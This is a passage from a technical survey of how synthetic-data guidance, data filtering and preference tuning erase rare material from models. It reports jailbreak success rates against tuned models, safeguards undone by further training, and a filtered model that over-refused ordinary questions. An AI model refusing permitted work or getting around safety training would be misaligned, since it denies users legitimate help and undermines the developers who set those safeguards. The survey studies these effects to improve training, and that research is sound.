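Lowering the scale from 10, the default for this generator, to 2 added 8.8 percentage points for the rarest classes, 6.8 for the middle group and 3.5 for the most common. Most of the benefit came from avoiding high scales, since 2 and 4 gave nearly the same results. The comparison covers only 9% of the classes and uses a smaller network than the main experiments. Chen and colleagues also reported each classifier's best validation score during training, which somewhat inflates all the figures, and gave no margins of error. A difference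 of one point could easily be noise, but the steady decline from 4 to 10 in every group is less likely to be.

Guidance may have had a larger effect on rare classes only because they depended more on generated images. A class with 20 real photographs received 1,260 generated ones, so more than 98% of its images were synthetic, whereas a class with 1,280 real photographs received none.

These classes are also rare only in the classifier's training set. The generator was trained on billions of images from the web, which may include plenty of examples of each class. The experiment therefore shows that strong guidance makes a generator less useful for filling gaps in a data set, which is a common reason for using one. It provides little evidence about situations that hardly ever appear in the generator's own training data.

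In a different setting, Chen and colleagues found the opposite result. They took a classifier already trained on ImageNet and retrained only its last layer on four smaller data sets, using 1 to 16 real examples per class plus generated images. A guidance scale of 10 worked better than a scale of 2 on all four. They suggest that when a classifier sees few synthetic images, the quality of each one matters more than variety. The classifier had also already learned much natural variation from real photographs, so it may have had less to gain from varied synthetic images.

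### Drawings, art and difficult photographs

If low guidance mainly preserves unusual material, it should help most on unusual test images. Sariyildiz et al. and Fan et al. both used three such tests. ImageNet-R contains artistic versions of ImageNet objects, ImageNet-Sketch contains drawings, and ImageNet-A contains photographs that researchers selected because a standard classifier got them wrong. The table compares guidance scales of 7.5 and 2, with class names as prompts. Fan et al.'s figures are for 64 million generated images.

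| Test images | Sariyildiz and colleagues, 100 classes: 7.5 → 2 | Gain in points | Fan and colleagues, 1,000 classes: 7.5 → 2 | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary photographs (ImageNet-V2) | 45.4% → 62.7% | 17.3 | 26.9% → 46.0% | 19.1 |
| Art (ImageNet-R) | 51.7% → 64.2% | 12.5 | 28.9% → 52.5% | 23.6 |
| Drawings (ImageNet-Sketch) | 29.9% → 41.8% | 11.9 | 18.0% → 32.4% | 14.4 |
| Difficult photographs (ImageNet-A) | 8.8% → 13.7% | 4.9 | 3.2% → 9.4% | 6.2 |

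Low guidance helped on every test, but the gain was smaller on the unusual images than on ordinary ones in five of the six comparisons. In the larger experiment, accuracy on difficult photographs nearly tripled, but the classifier still got nine out of ten of them wrong.

In the experiments of Fan and colleagues, classifiers trained on 1.3 million real photographs scored 42.2% on art and 31.2% on drawings, and those trained on synthetic images at a guidance scale of 2 scored higher on both. On difficult photographs, training on real images gave 18.7%, twice the score from synthetic ones. The synthetic images may have done well on art and drawings partly because Stable Diffusion often rendered some classes, such as pirate ships, as illustrations, as Sariyildiz and colleagues noticed. The difficult photographs are closer to the cases that matter for safety, such as an ordinary object in an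 odd position or poor light, and the choice of guidance scale solved only a small part of the problem with them.

Liang, Bhardwaj and Zhou (2024), in *Diffusion Curriculum*, used iWildCam, a collection of pictures from automatic wildlife cameras in which animals are often blurred or half hidden. They varied how closely each generated image followed a real photograph, which is a different control from the text guidance scale, and changed the mix of these images as training progressed. Accuracy rose by 2.7 points on out-of-distribution pictures (those unlike the training data) and by 2.1 points on familiar ones, so the extra benefit for unfamiliar pictures was again small.

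### Is lost diversity the cause?

Strong guidance makes labels more accurate, so wrong labels cannot explain why it hurts. Marwood and colleagues tested their generated images with a classifier trained on real photographs. It recognised 72.2% of the images made at a scale of 7.5 and 59.2% of those made at 2.5, yet a classifier trained on the second set was 17 points better than one trained on the first. A further check points to a lack of variety as the cause. When they trained and tested on generated images made at the same scale, accuracy was 98.8% at 7.5 and 91.0% at 2.5, so the images within each class at 7.5 must have been very uniform.

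Colour, lighting and artefacts are harder to rule out. Marwood and colleagues describe the images at a guidance scale of 7.5 as highly saturated and professionally composed, unlike typical ImageNet photographs, and this difference alone might make a classifier do badly on real photographs. Results from Fan and colleagues suggest that such differences contribute, because accuracy dropped by 13 points between scales of 6 and 10 while the diversity score fell only from 0.64 to 0.62.

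Images generated from bare class names at a guidance scale of 4 were about as recognisable as images generated from captions at a scale of 10, and slightly less diverse. Yet the class-name images trained the better classifier (41.6% against 33.6%), even though captions were the better prompts whenever the scales were equal. This comparison also suggests that either strong guidance does damage besides reducing diversity, or the diversity score misses some of the diversity that matters.

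With the scale fixed at 2, Fan and colleagues found that extra synthetic images helped most in classes that the generator depicted recognisably, while diversity within a class made almost no difference. They caution that their diversity score is noisy for single classes. For some classes, the generator mostly depicts the wrong object. When Marwood and colleagues prompted Stable Diffusion for a nail, it mostly produced screws, nuts and bolts, and making those images more varied would not teach a classifier to recognise nails.

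Marwood and colleagues tried to separate such shifts in meaning from diversity. They used CLIP, a model that represents images and text in the same space, to assign each generated image to a class. The error was 25.1% when they matched images to the nearest prompt and 18.0% when they matched them to the nearest class average of the generated images. They attribute the 18.0% to the spread of the images and the remaining 7.1 percentage points to a shift between what the prompt means and what the generator draws. These error rates don't measure how much each factor harms a classifier trained on the images.

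A cleaner test varies diversity while holding guidance fixed. Trabucco, Wani and colleagues (2025) did this in *Understanding Trade-offs When Conditioning Synthetic Data* for object detection, which requires locating objects as well as naming them. They generated images with SDXL, a later version of Stable Diffusion, using captions and outlines taken from real images. Detection improved as they drew the captions and outlines from a larger pool of real images while keeping the number of generated images constant. Synthetic data raised average precision, a standard measure of detection quality, by 13% for easy objects and by 50% for hard ones. However, the larger pool contained real images that the detector never trained on, so it added new information about the world as well as variety. The experiment supports diversity that matches real conditions, which random variation might not provide.

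*CLUE* (2025) describes a method that controls variety through random noise instead of the guidance scale. With plenty of noise, classifiers trained only on generated images improved from 78.5% to 83.2% as the training set grew from 2,700 to 27,000 images. With too little variety, the benefit of more images was unclear.

These experiments make lost diversity a likely cause of the damage from strong guidance, but probably not the only one. The measured size of the damage may be out of date, since most of the sweeps used early versions of Stable Diffusion. In 2022, Sariyildiz and colleagues generated 50 times as many images as ImageNet-100 contains and reached 73.3%, well below the 87.4% from real photographs. *Representation-Conditioned Diffusion Models for Guided Training Data Generation* (2026) reports that training on generated images can now give better results than training on the real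 ones for the same 100 classes, when the synthetic set is three times as large. That generator works from detailed image features instead of class names alone, so much of the variety comes from its input. A better generator could make the choice of guidance scale less important, but comparing real and synthetic data at a single guidance scale cannot show whether it does.

### Mixing in real photographs

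Few developers need to train on generated images alone, and adding real photographs can reduce the effect of guidance. Akbarian Bafghi, Harilal and colleagues (2024) tested this in *MixDiff* with SimCLR, which learns without labels by matching two altered versions of the same picture. In their variant, one of the two is a generated variation of the real photograph. They tried guidance scales of 2, 3, 6, 8 and 12 on ImageNet-100, then trained a simple classifier on real labelled photographs. Accuracy changed noticeably with the scale when the main training used only generated images, but stayed almost constant, with a slight drop at 12, when it used both real and generated images.

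When the main training included no real images, a guidance scale of 8 worked better than a scale of 3, contrary to the usual pattern. This may be because the generator starts each image from a different real photograph, which provides more variety than a class name can. Guidance would then remove less of that variety.

Chen and colleagues' results fit awkwardly with this reassurance, because the guidance scale still mattered even though half of the images in their batches were real. The two experiments differ in labels, generators and training methods, but the supply of real photographs is probably important. In the *MixDiff* experiment, every generated image had a real counterpart, and every class had about 1,300 photographs. In Chen and colleagues' experiment, the classes most sensitive to guidance had 20 or fewer. Real photographs of common classes may do little to protect a rare one,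 so a developer would need real examples of the rare case, but developers often generate images because they lack such examples.

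## How filtering removes rare material

Developers can also lose real examples of a rare case when they filter data before training, as they do with most large data sets. A typical filter scores each document for quality or harmfulness and drops those on the wrong side of a threshold. Developers filter model outputs too, often by generating n answers to a prompt and keeping the one with the highest score (best-of-n selection). Both methods only choose among existing samples, so we can calculate their effect on a rare case with simple arithmetic.

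### Thresholds

Suppose 1% of a million documents are rare, and a quality filter keeps 30% of these and 90% of the rest. The filter keeps 3,000 rare documents and 891,000 others, so the rare share falls from 1% to 0.34%. After three such independent passes in total, 270 rare documents remain, or 0.04% of the data. The same calculation applies when developers filter one model's output before training the next model on it.

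How much several filters remove together depends on how independent they are. Running the same filter twice removes nothing new, but a language filter, a quality filter and a toxicity filter may each reject the same kind of document for a different reason. Real filters are usually only partly independent, so three of them would remove less than in the example.

If every document of a rare kind scores below the threshold, the filter removes them all, and collecting more data from the same source won't bring that kind back. Even when some get through, they are probably unrepresentative. For example, the dialect posts that pass a filter trained on Wikipedia are likely to be the ones with the least dialect in them.

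### Best-of-n selection

Let u be an output's quality quantile, meaning the share of the model's outputs that score lower. The best of n outputs lies below quantile u only if all n do, which has probability uⁿ. Differentiating this gives the factor by which selection changes the probability of an output at quantile u:

$$\frac{p_{\text{best}}(x)}{p(x)} = n\,u^{\,n-1}$$

*The Asymptotics of Language Model Alignment with Memory* (2026) derives the same factor. The result is again the tilted distribution, with the quantile as the score and k = n − 1.

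| Quality quantile u | Best of 4 | Best of 16 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 16 times less likely | 67 million times less likely |
| 0.5 (median) | 2 times less likely | 2,048 times less likely |
| 0.75 | 1.7 times more likely | 4.7 times less likely |
| 0.9 | 2.9 times more likely | 3.3 times more likely |
| 1 (the best) | 4 times more likely | 16 times more likely |

With n = 16, every output below the 83rd percentile becomes less likely. The effect on a rare group depends on where its members score. A group that makes up 1% of outputs keeps that share if its scores are spread evenly over the whole range, but its share falls to about 1 in 3.3 million if they are spread evenly over the lower half.

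Unlike a threshold, selection never makes the probability of these outputs zero, so a developer could in principle find them by drawing more samples. But among 10,000 selected outputs, the expected number from the second group is 0.003.

Summary measures of how far a model has moved can fail to reflect this damage. *Theoretical guarantees on the best-of-n alignment policy* (2024) analyses the KL divergence between the selected and original outputs. When ties and repeated outputs are negligible, the divergence equals log n − (n − 1)/n, or about 1.8 for n = 16. A hard threshold that keeps the top 16% of outputs gives the same value, but it eliminates the median output, while best-of-16 makes that output 2,048 times rarer.

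### What web filters remove

Audits of web data show which kinds of text are least likely to pass a filter. In *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora* (2021), Dodge and colleagues examined C4, a widely used collection of English web pages. Its creators had removed every page containing a word from a list of "bad" words. Only 31% of the excluded pages fell into groups that were largely sexual, while other groups concerned science, medicine, health, law or politics. The blocklist removed 42% of pages in African American English and 32% of those in Hispanic-aligned English, compared with 6.2% in White-aligned English.

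After filtering, African American English accounted for 0.07% of the pages. Its share before the blocklist, calculated from the removal rates, was about 0.11%. The blocklist therefore cut the share by more than a third, but the dialect was already very rare. These figures depend on a dialect classifier trained on tweets, which may misjudge longer web pages.

Quality classifiers have subtler biases. *Whose Language Counts as High Quality?* (Gururangan, Card and colleagues, 2022) rebuilt the filter for GPT-3, an early large language model from OpenAI. The filter scores text by its resemblance to Wikipedia, books and popular web articles. Applied to 910,000 articles from American high school newspapers, it gave higher scores to articles from schools in wealthier, more educated and more urban areas. Each effect was modest. For instance, a doubling of local home values went with a rise of one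 percentage point in the average score, and all the school and neighbourhood factors together explained only 14% of the variation between schools.

Subject and style mattered more. Opinion pieces about Donald Trump and the presidential election scored 35 points higher than pieces about food, and pieces using "I" or "you" scored 5 points lower than others. The filter did not distinguish reliable news outlets from unreliable ones. Lower scores for first-person writing could matter for safety because people usually describe their own symptoms or distress in the first person, though Gururangan and colleagues did not test such text.

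*What Are They Filtering Out?* (Stranisci and Hardmeier, 2025) surveyed 55 technical reports on language models and tested the filters described in them. The filters reduced harmful content but also made groups vulnerable to discrimination even less represented. *Epistemic Injustice in Language Models* (Stranisci, Pranav and colleagues, 2026) compared four filters, including the C4 blocklist, on sentences that at least one filter had flagged. The blocklist flagged 76.8% of these sentences that mentioned transgender people and 48.5% of those that mentioned cisgender people. A list of racist and misogynist slurs showed the opposite pattern, flagging 3.5% of the sentences about transgender people and 5.7% of those about cisgender people.

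The filters also gave different results for mentions of Central Americans. Among sentences with these mentions that at least one filter flagged, the blocklist flagged 99.3% and a toxicity classifier flagged 8.1%. These percentages don't measure the share of all Central American mentions that each filter would remove.

Stranisci and colleagues also tested three guardrails, which are models that check prompts and answers after deployment. All three flagged transgender mentions more often than cisgender ones, so text about transgender people can face a second filter at this stage. Two of the guardrails agreed moderately with the blocklist, so these checks are partly redundant.

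Two student annotators would have kept 88.5% of the filter-flagged text they reviewed. This probably overstates the error rate on ordinary web pages, because the 500 sentences in the review were chosen to include many on which the systems disagreed.

Some regions and topics are scarce for reasons other than these filters. An audit described in *FineWeb-CLaR* (2026) found that two large web collections had text on every combination of region and cultural topic it examined, but the amount differed more than a hundredfold between regions. The usual pipeline also tends to drop minority dialects and languages with little text online because language detection is unreliable for them, according to *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026).

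Developers keep using quality filters because filtering improves test results. In *A Pretrainer's Guide to Training Data*, Longpre, Yauney and colleagues (2023) trained models with 1.5 billion parameters on filtered and unfiltered versions of C4. Removing the lowest-scoring 9% of documents improved question answering by 2.5% on average, although performance on questions about books fell by 2.2%. A stricter filter that removed 54% of documents still improved question answering by 0.7% on average, but performance on questions about books fell by 6.7%.

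Benchmarks may also favour the same material as the filters. *Gaperon* (2025) reports that FineWeb-Edu, a popular collection filtered for educational value, leans toward subjects that help on standard tests. *Gaperon* adds a more broadly filtered collection to compensate. *Removing Noise, not Finding Gold* (2025) finds that quality classifiers help mainly by removing bad text, and that training on the documents they rate highly does not speed up learning on lower-quality text. A filter can therefore improve benchmark scores without preparing a model for the informal or unusual writing it removed.

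### Toxic text and the ability to recognise it

Toxic text is a harder case because developers remove it on purpose but may want the finished model to recognise it. Longpre and colleagues trained models on versions of C4 filtered at several toxicity thresholds. They then trained each model further on labelled examples of offensive language and measured how well it identified new ones. The table gives changes relative to a model trained on all of C4.

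| Share of C4 kept | Toxicity identification | Toxic output | Question answering |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | −0.9% | −9.0% | −0.7% |
| 86% | −1.6% | −23.8% | −1.2% |
| 76% | −1.8% | −35.0% | −2.0% |
| 61% | −5.2% | −52.1% | −2.7% |
| 92%, with the *least* toxic text removed | +1.4% | +15.6% | +1.7% |

The strictest filter halved toxic output and made the model only slightly worse, on average, at identifying toxic text. But the decline was mostly on difficult examples. On the hardest test set, drawn from an adversarial collection of hate speech, AUC fell from 0.842 to 0.756. On another set, it fell only from 0.911 to 0.902.

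Losing training data cannot be the whole explanation, because the quality filter that removed 54% of C4 improved identification by 1.8%. The small changes in the table are less certain, because Longpre and colleagues report two sets of results for unfiltered C4 that differ by up to 1.9 points on a single test. A similarly strict toxicity filter on the Pile, a collection with more books and academic writing, reduced identification by only 2.7%.

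Li, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*, avoided the problem of shrinking data by adding toxic text to a fixed amount of clean text. They trained one-billion-parameter models on C4 plus posts from 4chan, an anonymous forum known for offensive content. The posts made up 0% to 25% of the data, and they trained two models on each mixture. As the share of posts rose, the models got better at detecting toxicity and, up to a share of 20%, also produced more of it.

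The extra toxicity was easier to remove afterwards. Li and colleagues tried several methods, including inference-time intervention, which shifts a model's internal activity away from a chosen attribute as it generates text. The table shows toxicity scores from 0 to 100 (lower is better) on prompts about minority groups.

| Treatment after pretraining | Clean data only | With 10% from 4chan |
|---|---|---|
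| None | 41.4 | 49.5 |
| Instruction to avoid toxic content | 32.1 | 29.1 |
| Weak intervention | 36.3 | 16.3 |
| Strong intervention | 19.8 | 2.6 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 39.3 | 37.6 |
| DPO, a form of preference tuning | 38.9 | 27.5 |

The weak intervention gives the fairest comparison, because both models predicted ordinary text about equally well under it. The strong intervention did more damage to the model trained on 4chan text, raising its prediction loss from 2.62 to 3.23. Toxicity after intervention was lowest when toxic text made up 10% of the training data, and rose again at higher shares.

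Li and colleagues also attacked the models with 200 prompts designed to draw out harmful answers. With strong intervention, 38.5% of the attacks succeeded against the model whose training data included 4chan, and 46% succeeded against the model trained only on clean data. With only 200 prompts, a gap of this size could be due to chance.

Removing toxic text can also have benefits that these tests don't capture. In a small-model experiment in *Bias Dynamics in BabyLMs* (2026), dropping the 3.39% of sentences that were toxic significantly reduced social bias and slightly worsened performance. Dropping the same number of harmless sentences worsened performance equally but reduced bias less. The drop in performance therefore seems to have come from having less text, and the reduction in bias from removing toxicity.

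### Removing dangerous knowledge

Filtering works better when the aim is to keep a model from learning specialised facts. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) trained 6.9-billion-parameter models on 550 billion tokens, with and without documents related to biological threats. The strict filter removed any document with at least two blocklisted terms, which excluded 8.42% of the main training documents. The filtered models did much worse on questions about the target topics, and scored no better than chance when they had to answer without seeing a list of options.

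O'Brien and colleagues found that the filtered models lost no general ability on tests of common sense, reading and 53 academic subjects outside biology. The models also resisted attempts to restore the knowledge through 10,000 steps of further training on about 300 million tokens of relevant text, whereas other safeguards usually fail within a few hundred steps.

The filter still removed much more than necessary. For the final phase of training, O'Brien and colleagues also had a classifier review the documents caught by the blocklist. This reduced the share of documents removed from 9.36% to 4.96%, so the classifier cleared nearly half of the blocked documents. They warn that removing so much text may have effects that standard benchmarks miss. These could include worse performance on rare but legitimate biology questions.

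Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, tested a more precise method, hiding individual medical tokens instead of dropping whole documents. Medicine served as a harmless stand-in for dangerous knowledge, and the models had between 61 million and 1.8 billion parameters. At the largest size, the model trained with token filtering predicted medical text about as well as an unfiltered model trained with 1/7,000 of the computing power. With document filtering, the fraction was about 1/30.

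Both kinds of filtering brought scores on two medical exams down to about chance. Token filtering also slightly reduced biology scores, but neither kind noticeably affected scores in other sciences or in non-science subjects. Filtering became more effective as models grew, so the results are less likely to hold only for small models.

*Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) reports that one version of filtering was ineffective on gpt-oss, an openly released model from OpenAI. It remains unclear how well filtering can separate closely linked skills, such as attacking and defending computer systems.

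Labelling errors also limit filtering. *Beyond Data Filtering* (2025) describes an alternative that confines dangerous knowledge to designated parts of the model, which developers can then delete. Earlier methods of this type still worked when developers had identified only half of the harmful samples. This tolerance for missed samples could reduce the pressure to filter so broadly that developers also remove harmless material.

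### Knowledge to leave out and cases to recognise

The results on toxicity and biology are compatible because they concern different things. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that precise scientific knowledge comes from a small share of documents, so a filter can remove most of its sources. Toxicity is a tendency that a model can show without specialised knowledge, using words that also appear in harmless text. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) similarly concludes that filtering seems to work better for broad fields of knowledge than for narrower behaviours.

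A safe model may need to recognise a dangerous request without knowing how to fulfil it. To test whether this is possible, Rathi and Radford trained their largest models to refuse medical questions and answer ordinary ones. The model trained with hidden medical tokens refused medical questions twice as often as the unfiltered model, with no notable increase in refusals of ordinary questions. The model trained with document filtering refused ordinary questions almost as often as medical ones.

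Rathi and Radford think the first model learned to separate familiar words from unfamiliar ones. This is enough to recognise a whole field. A simple classifier using the filtered models' internal activity could tell medical from non-medical text almost as well as one using an unfiltered model's, but it did poorly at telling neurology from infectious disease. A model with that weakness might correctly refuse every medical question but be unable to identify the ones that describe an emergency.

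Developers can supply some of the missing knowledge later. O'Brien and colleagues found that their filtered models answered biology questions well when the prompt included a relevant passage. They suggest that companies could give trusted users access to a database of such material. This helps less with recognizing rare cases, because a system often has to detect that a case is unusual before it can look up the right passage.

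## Why preference tuning concentrates a language model's answers

Even when rare material survives filtering, preference tuning can make a language model very unlikely to produce it. Some of this drop in probability would occur even with a perfect reward and perfect training, because it is part of the optimal solution to the usual objective. Flawed rewards and imperfect training can add to it.

### From comparisons to a tuned model

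Developers start with a base model, which has learned to continue text. In supervised fine-tuning (SFT), they train it to imitate example answers. Raters then compare pairs of answers to the same prompt, and a separate reward model learns to predict their choices. In the usual Bradley–Terry model, the odds that raters prefer answer A to answer B are e raised to the power of A's reward minus B's, so answers with equal rewards are equally likely to be preferred.

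In the last stage, reinforcement learning, the language model generates answers and training makes the high-scoring ones more likely. A KL penalty with weight β keeps the language model close to a reference model, usually the one that SFT produced. For mathematics and coding, a program that checks answers often replaces the reward model. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains the language model on the compared pairs without a separate reward model.

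SFT can lose rare answers before preference tuning begins. *A Quantitative Characterization of Forgetting in Post-Training* (2026) proves, for a simplified model consisting of a mixture of Gaussians, that ideal imitation gives zero probability to every kind of output missing from the examples. Real training doesn't reach that ideal, but later stages start from whatever SFT has kept.

### The ideal result

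For a given prompt, let π_ref(y) be the reference model's probability of answer y, and r(y) its reward. Reinforcement learning looks for the distribution π that maximises

$$J(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}[r(y)] - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}})$$

The KL divergence is the average of log π(y) − log π_ref(y) over the model's own answers. Substituting this and collecting terms gives

$$J(\pi) = -\beta\,\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\Big[\log \pi(y) - \log\big(\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta}\big)\Big]$$

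Let Z be the sum of π_ref(y)·exp(r(y)/β) over all answers. Dividing by Z turns that expression into a probability distribution, π*, and the objective becomes β log Z − β KL(π‖π*). The first term is constant. The divergence is never negative and equals zero only when π = π*, so the best possible model is the tilted distribution with strength k = 1/β:

$$\pi^*(y) = \frac{1}{Z}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\,\exp\!\big(r(y)/\beta\big)$$

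Z cancels when we compare two answers, so a reward gap of Δ multiplies their odds by exp(Δ/β). Suppose answer A starts at 90% and answer B at 10%, A scores 0.1 higher, and β is 0.05, the value Kirk and colleagues used. The odds favoring A then grow by a factor of e², or about 7.4, from 9:1 to about 66:1, and B falls from 10% to about 1.5%.

| β | B's share if it scores 0.1 lower | If the scores are equal | If B scores 0.1 higher |
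|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9.1% | 10% | 10.9% |
| 0.1 | 3.9% | 10% | 23% |
| 0.05 | 1.5% | 10% | 45% |
| 0.01 | 0.0005% | 10% | 99.96% |

When two answers have equal rewards, tuning keeps their starting ratio the same at every β, so it does not restore answers that were already rare. At β = 0.05, B would need a reward 0.11 higher than A's to become equally likely. An answer that started with a probability of 1 in 1,000 would need a reward about 0.35 higher to match a single answer that started with all the remaining probability.

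A rare correct answer can still become more common when the model stops giving wrong answers. For example, a model might solve a problem by a common method 40% of the time, by a rare method 0.4% of the time, and otherwise fail. Eliminating the failures raises the rare method's share to about 1%, but it remains 100 times rarer than the common method.

Under the same formula, the optimum gives every answer some probability if the reference model does, but that probability can be very small. At β = 0.01, the lower-scoring B in the table would appear about once in 200,000 answers. *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) concludes from the nonzero probabilities that the KL penalty prevents collapse, but this is true only if collapse means a probability of exactly zero.

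### Does the direction of the KL penalty matter?

GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2026), in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning for Generative Modelling Is Designed to Mode Collapse*, argue that losing diversity is often the correct solution to the problem developers set, so a better training algorithm would not prevent it. At β = 0.001, which they describe as a common setting, a reward gap of 0.1 multiplies the odds of the higher-reward answer by more than 10⁴³.

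They checked the formula in a toy problem with 100 possible outputs. Two of these were good, with rewards of 0.75 and 1.0, but the reference distribution gave more probability to the one with the lower reward. The formula predicted that training would switch to the better output once β fell below about 0.13, and the switch happened between 0.15 and 0.10.

When correct answers receive equal rewards, the optimum keeps whatever variety the reference model had among them, so the result is narrow only if the reference model was already narrow. "Designed to mode collapse" is therefore a little strong for this case.

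The shape of the target distribution matters more than the direction of the KL penalty, though many researchers blame the direction. The usual penalty, KL(π‖π_ref), is the reverse KL, which has a reputation for "mode seeking", or settling on one peak of a distribution, while the forward KL, KL(π_ref‖π), has one for covering every peak. GX-Chen and colleagues point out that these reputations come from fitting a model too simple to match its target, such as a single bell curve fitted to two peaks. A sufficiently flexible model can match the target with either KL.

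Changing the penalty also changes the target. With a forward penalty, the optimum is

$$\pi_{\text{fwd}}(y) = \frac{\beta\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)}{\Lambda - r(y)}$$

where Λ is a constant, larger than the highest reward, that makes the probabilities add up to one. With equal rewards, this also leaves the starting ratio unchanged. GX-Chen and colleagues conclude that coverage depends mainly on β, the rewards and the reference model, and much less on the type of KL.

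That conclusion fits their definition of coverage, which requires every high-reward answer to have a high probability. The type of penalty can matter a great deal for rare answers. When B scores 0.1 lower at β = 0.01, the forward penalty leaves it with 0.9% of answers, while the reverse penalty leaves 0.0005%. At β = 0.001, the forward penalty leaves about 0.1%, and the reverse penalty leaves practically none. These are ideal values, and GX-Chen and colleagues found that neither penalty preserved diversity in practice unless the rewards were changed.

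Other researchers still see changing the divergence as a remedy. *The Choice of Divergence* (2026) argues that alternatives to reverse KL could prevent the loss of pass@k, and *Beyond Mode Collapse* (2026) directly blames reverse KL's mode seeking. The two sides are partly addressing different questions, because *Beyond Mode Collapse* changes how training approaches a target, whereas GX-Chen and colleagues mostly ask which target a given penalty creates.

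### Rewards that favour the typical answer

If raters prefer familiar text, answers that are equally good no longer receive equal rewards. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Sampling*, call this typicality bias and write the reward as true usefulness plus α·log π_ref(y), where α is the strength of the bias. Substituting this into the optimum gives

$$\pi^*(y) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(y)^{\,1+\alpha/\beta}\,\exp\!\big(r_{\text{true}}(y)/\beta\big)$$

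When two answers are equally useful, typicality then increases the share of the one that was already more common. If α equals β, the exponent is 2, and two such answers with starting probabilities of 90% and 10% end at about 99% and 1%.

Zhang and colleagues tested for the bias on 6,874 pairs of answers from HelpSteer, a dataset in which people rated correctness and helpfulness separately. Both answers in each pair had the same correctness rating. Raters tended to find the more typical answer more helpful, with typicality measured as the average log-probability per token under a base model. An answer's chance of being rated more helpful rose by 17 to 19 percentage points when the difference between its typicality and the other answer's went from one standard deviation below the mean to one above.

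On four other preference datasets, the base model also gave the preferred answer a higher probability in 52% to 62% of pairs, depending on the dataset and the model. Some of those preferences came from AI models instead of people. There is therefore good evidence that preferred text tends to be typical, but weaker evidence that raters are biased. A clear, well-organised answer may be both more predictable and more helpful than a muddled one that is equally correct.

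The estimated α was 0.57 with one base model and 0.65 with another. These figures can't be used directly in the formula above, because they were estimated with the average log-probability per token and the formula uses the log-probability of the whole answer. But a rough calculation shows why a modest bias could matter. If two equally useful answers differ by 0.4 in average log-probability per token, a weight of 0.57 creates a reward gap of 0.23. At β = 0.05, that gap multiplies the odds in favor of the more probable answer by almost 100.

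Preference tuning amplifies other small biases in the same way. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) cites evidence that RLHF, the reinforcement-learning form of preference tuning, greatly magnified a slight preference for longer answers. *One Bias After Another* (2026) suggests that reward models may also favour the styles of the language models that generated their training data.

AI raters could make typicality bias worse if preference tuning made them favor predictable text. *Is the Judge Its Twin?* (Nik Khah and Bahreini, 2026) tested this with two families of seven-billion-parameter models, which judged pairs of short stories before and after tuning. When the models were asked which story was better, no tuned model's estimated preference for the more predictable one grew by as much as one percentage point. But the study used only ten story prompts and could not exclude growth of about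 five points for the most different pairs. Even a move from an even split to 55% corresponds to a reward gap of 0.2, which at β = 0.05 would shift the odds 55-fold.

### One reward for people who disagree

A single reward can also nearly erase a minority's preferences. Suppose 60% of raters prefer answer A, 40% prefer answer B, and the model initially gives each answer half the time. The Bradley–Terry reward gap is log(0.6/0.4), or 0.41. At β = 1, the optimal model reproduces the raters' 60:40 split. At β = 0.05, the ratio of A to B rises from 1.5 to 1.5²⁰, and B's share falls to 0.03%.

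The reward model in this example predicts the raters' choices exactly, so the loss comes from using one reward for everyone and then tuning strongly to maximise it. Zhang and colleagues trace versions of this explanation to 2024 papers by Chakraborty and colleagues, on single reward models, and by Xiao and colleagues, on how KL-regularised tuning amplifies majority preferences. The mechanism follows from the formula, but how much it contributes in practice depends on how often raters disagree and how small β is.

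### Training that overshoots the ideal

Some models end up with a narrower range of answers than the ideal result. GX-Chen and colleagues trained a small language model, Qwen2.5-3B, to output either 1 or 2 at random. A program gave a reward of 1 for either number and 0 for anything else. They repeated the training with several values of β and several random seeds, and all but one of the ordinary runs produced a model that gave only one answer. In most cases that answer was 1, which the model had been more likely to output from the start.

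The optimum would have kept the original ratio of 1s to 2s. This explains why training did not balance the two answers, but not why one of them vanished. Typicality bias cannot explain the disappearance either, because no rater was involved.

One possible reason is that the language model cannot represent the ideal distribution exactly. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) shows that when β is small, a slight gain in correctness can outweigh a large loss of variety. For example, a reference model that is right half the time might be tuned into one of two models. The first is right 99% of the time and keeps all the variety among correct answers. The second is right 99.9% of the time but nearly always gives one answer that the reference model produced 1% of the time. The second scores higher on the objective whenever β is below about 0.002. This matches reverse KL's reputation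 for mode seeking, which GX-Chen and colleagues accept for models that cannot match their target.

Sinha, Elango and Liu (2026), in *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning*, blame the way training amplifies common answers. They analyse training on reward alone, without a KL penalty. An answer's advantage, a, is its reward minus the model's current average reward. For answers i and j with probabilities p_i and p_j, idealised training changes the log odds at the rate

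$$\frac{d}{dt}\log\frac{p_i}{p_j} = p_i a_i - p_j a_j$$

If two answers are equally good and better than average, training gives the more common one a larger increase in probability. This widens its lead and makes the next increase even more unequal.

The equation supports a weaker conclusion than the paper's claim of exponential and inevitable collapse. If every answer earns the same reward, all advantages are zero and nothing changes. If correct answers earn 1 and wrong ones 0, the advantage of a correct answer equals the share of wrong answers. With two correct answers at 60% and 20%, the log odds of the first over the second grow at a rate of 0.08. When the two shares are 75% and 24%, leaving only 1% of answers wrong, the rate is about 0.005. The shift toward the more common correct answer therefore slows sharply as the model improves, though it never quite stops.

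Sinha and colleagues also say that the result holds with KL regularisation, but the penalty changes the objective, and the new optimum keeps equally good answers in their original ratio. Their account applies best when developers leave out the penalty, as some do when training on checkable answers (RLHF Book, *Lecture 10*). Without the penalty, if one answer is strictly the best, the optimum is to give only that answer. *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (2022) stresses that this would happen even if the reward captured human preferences perfectly.

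Sinha and colleagues trained a model on a small grid with two equally rewarded destinations, one reachable by 35 paths and the other by 7. With standard training, the model reached both early on but ended up going to the first nearly every time, even with a bonus for randomness. If it had used all 42 paths equally, it would have gone to the second one time in six.

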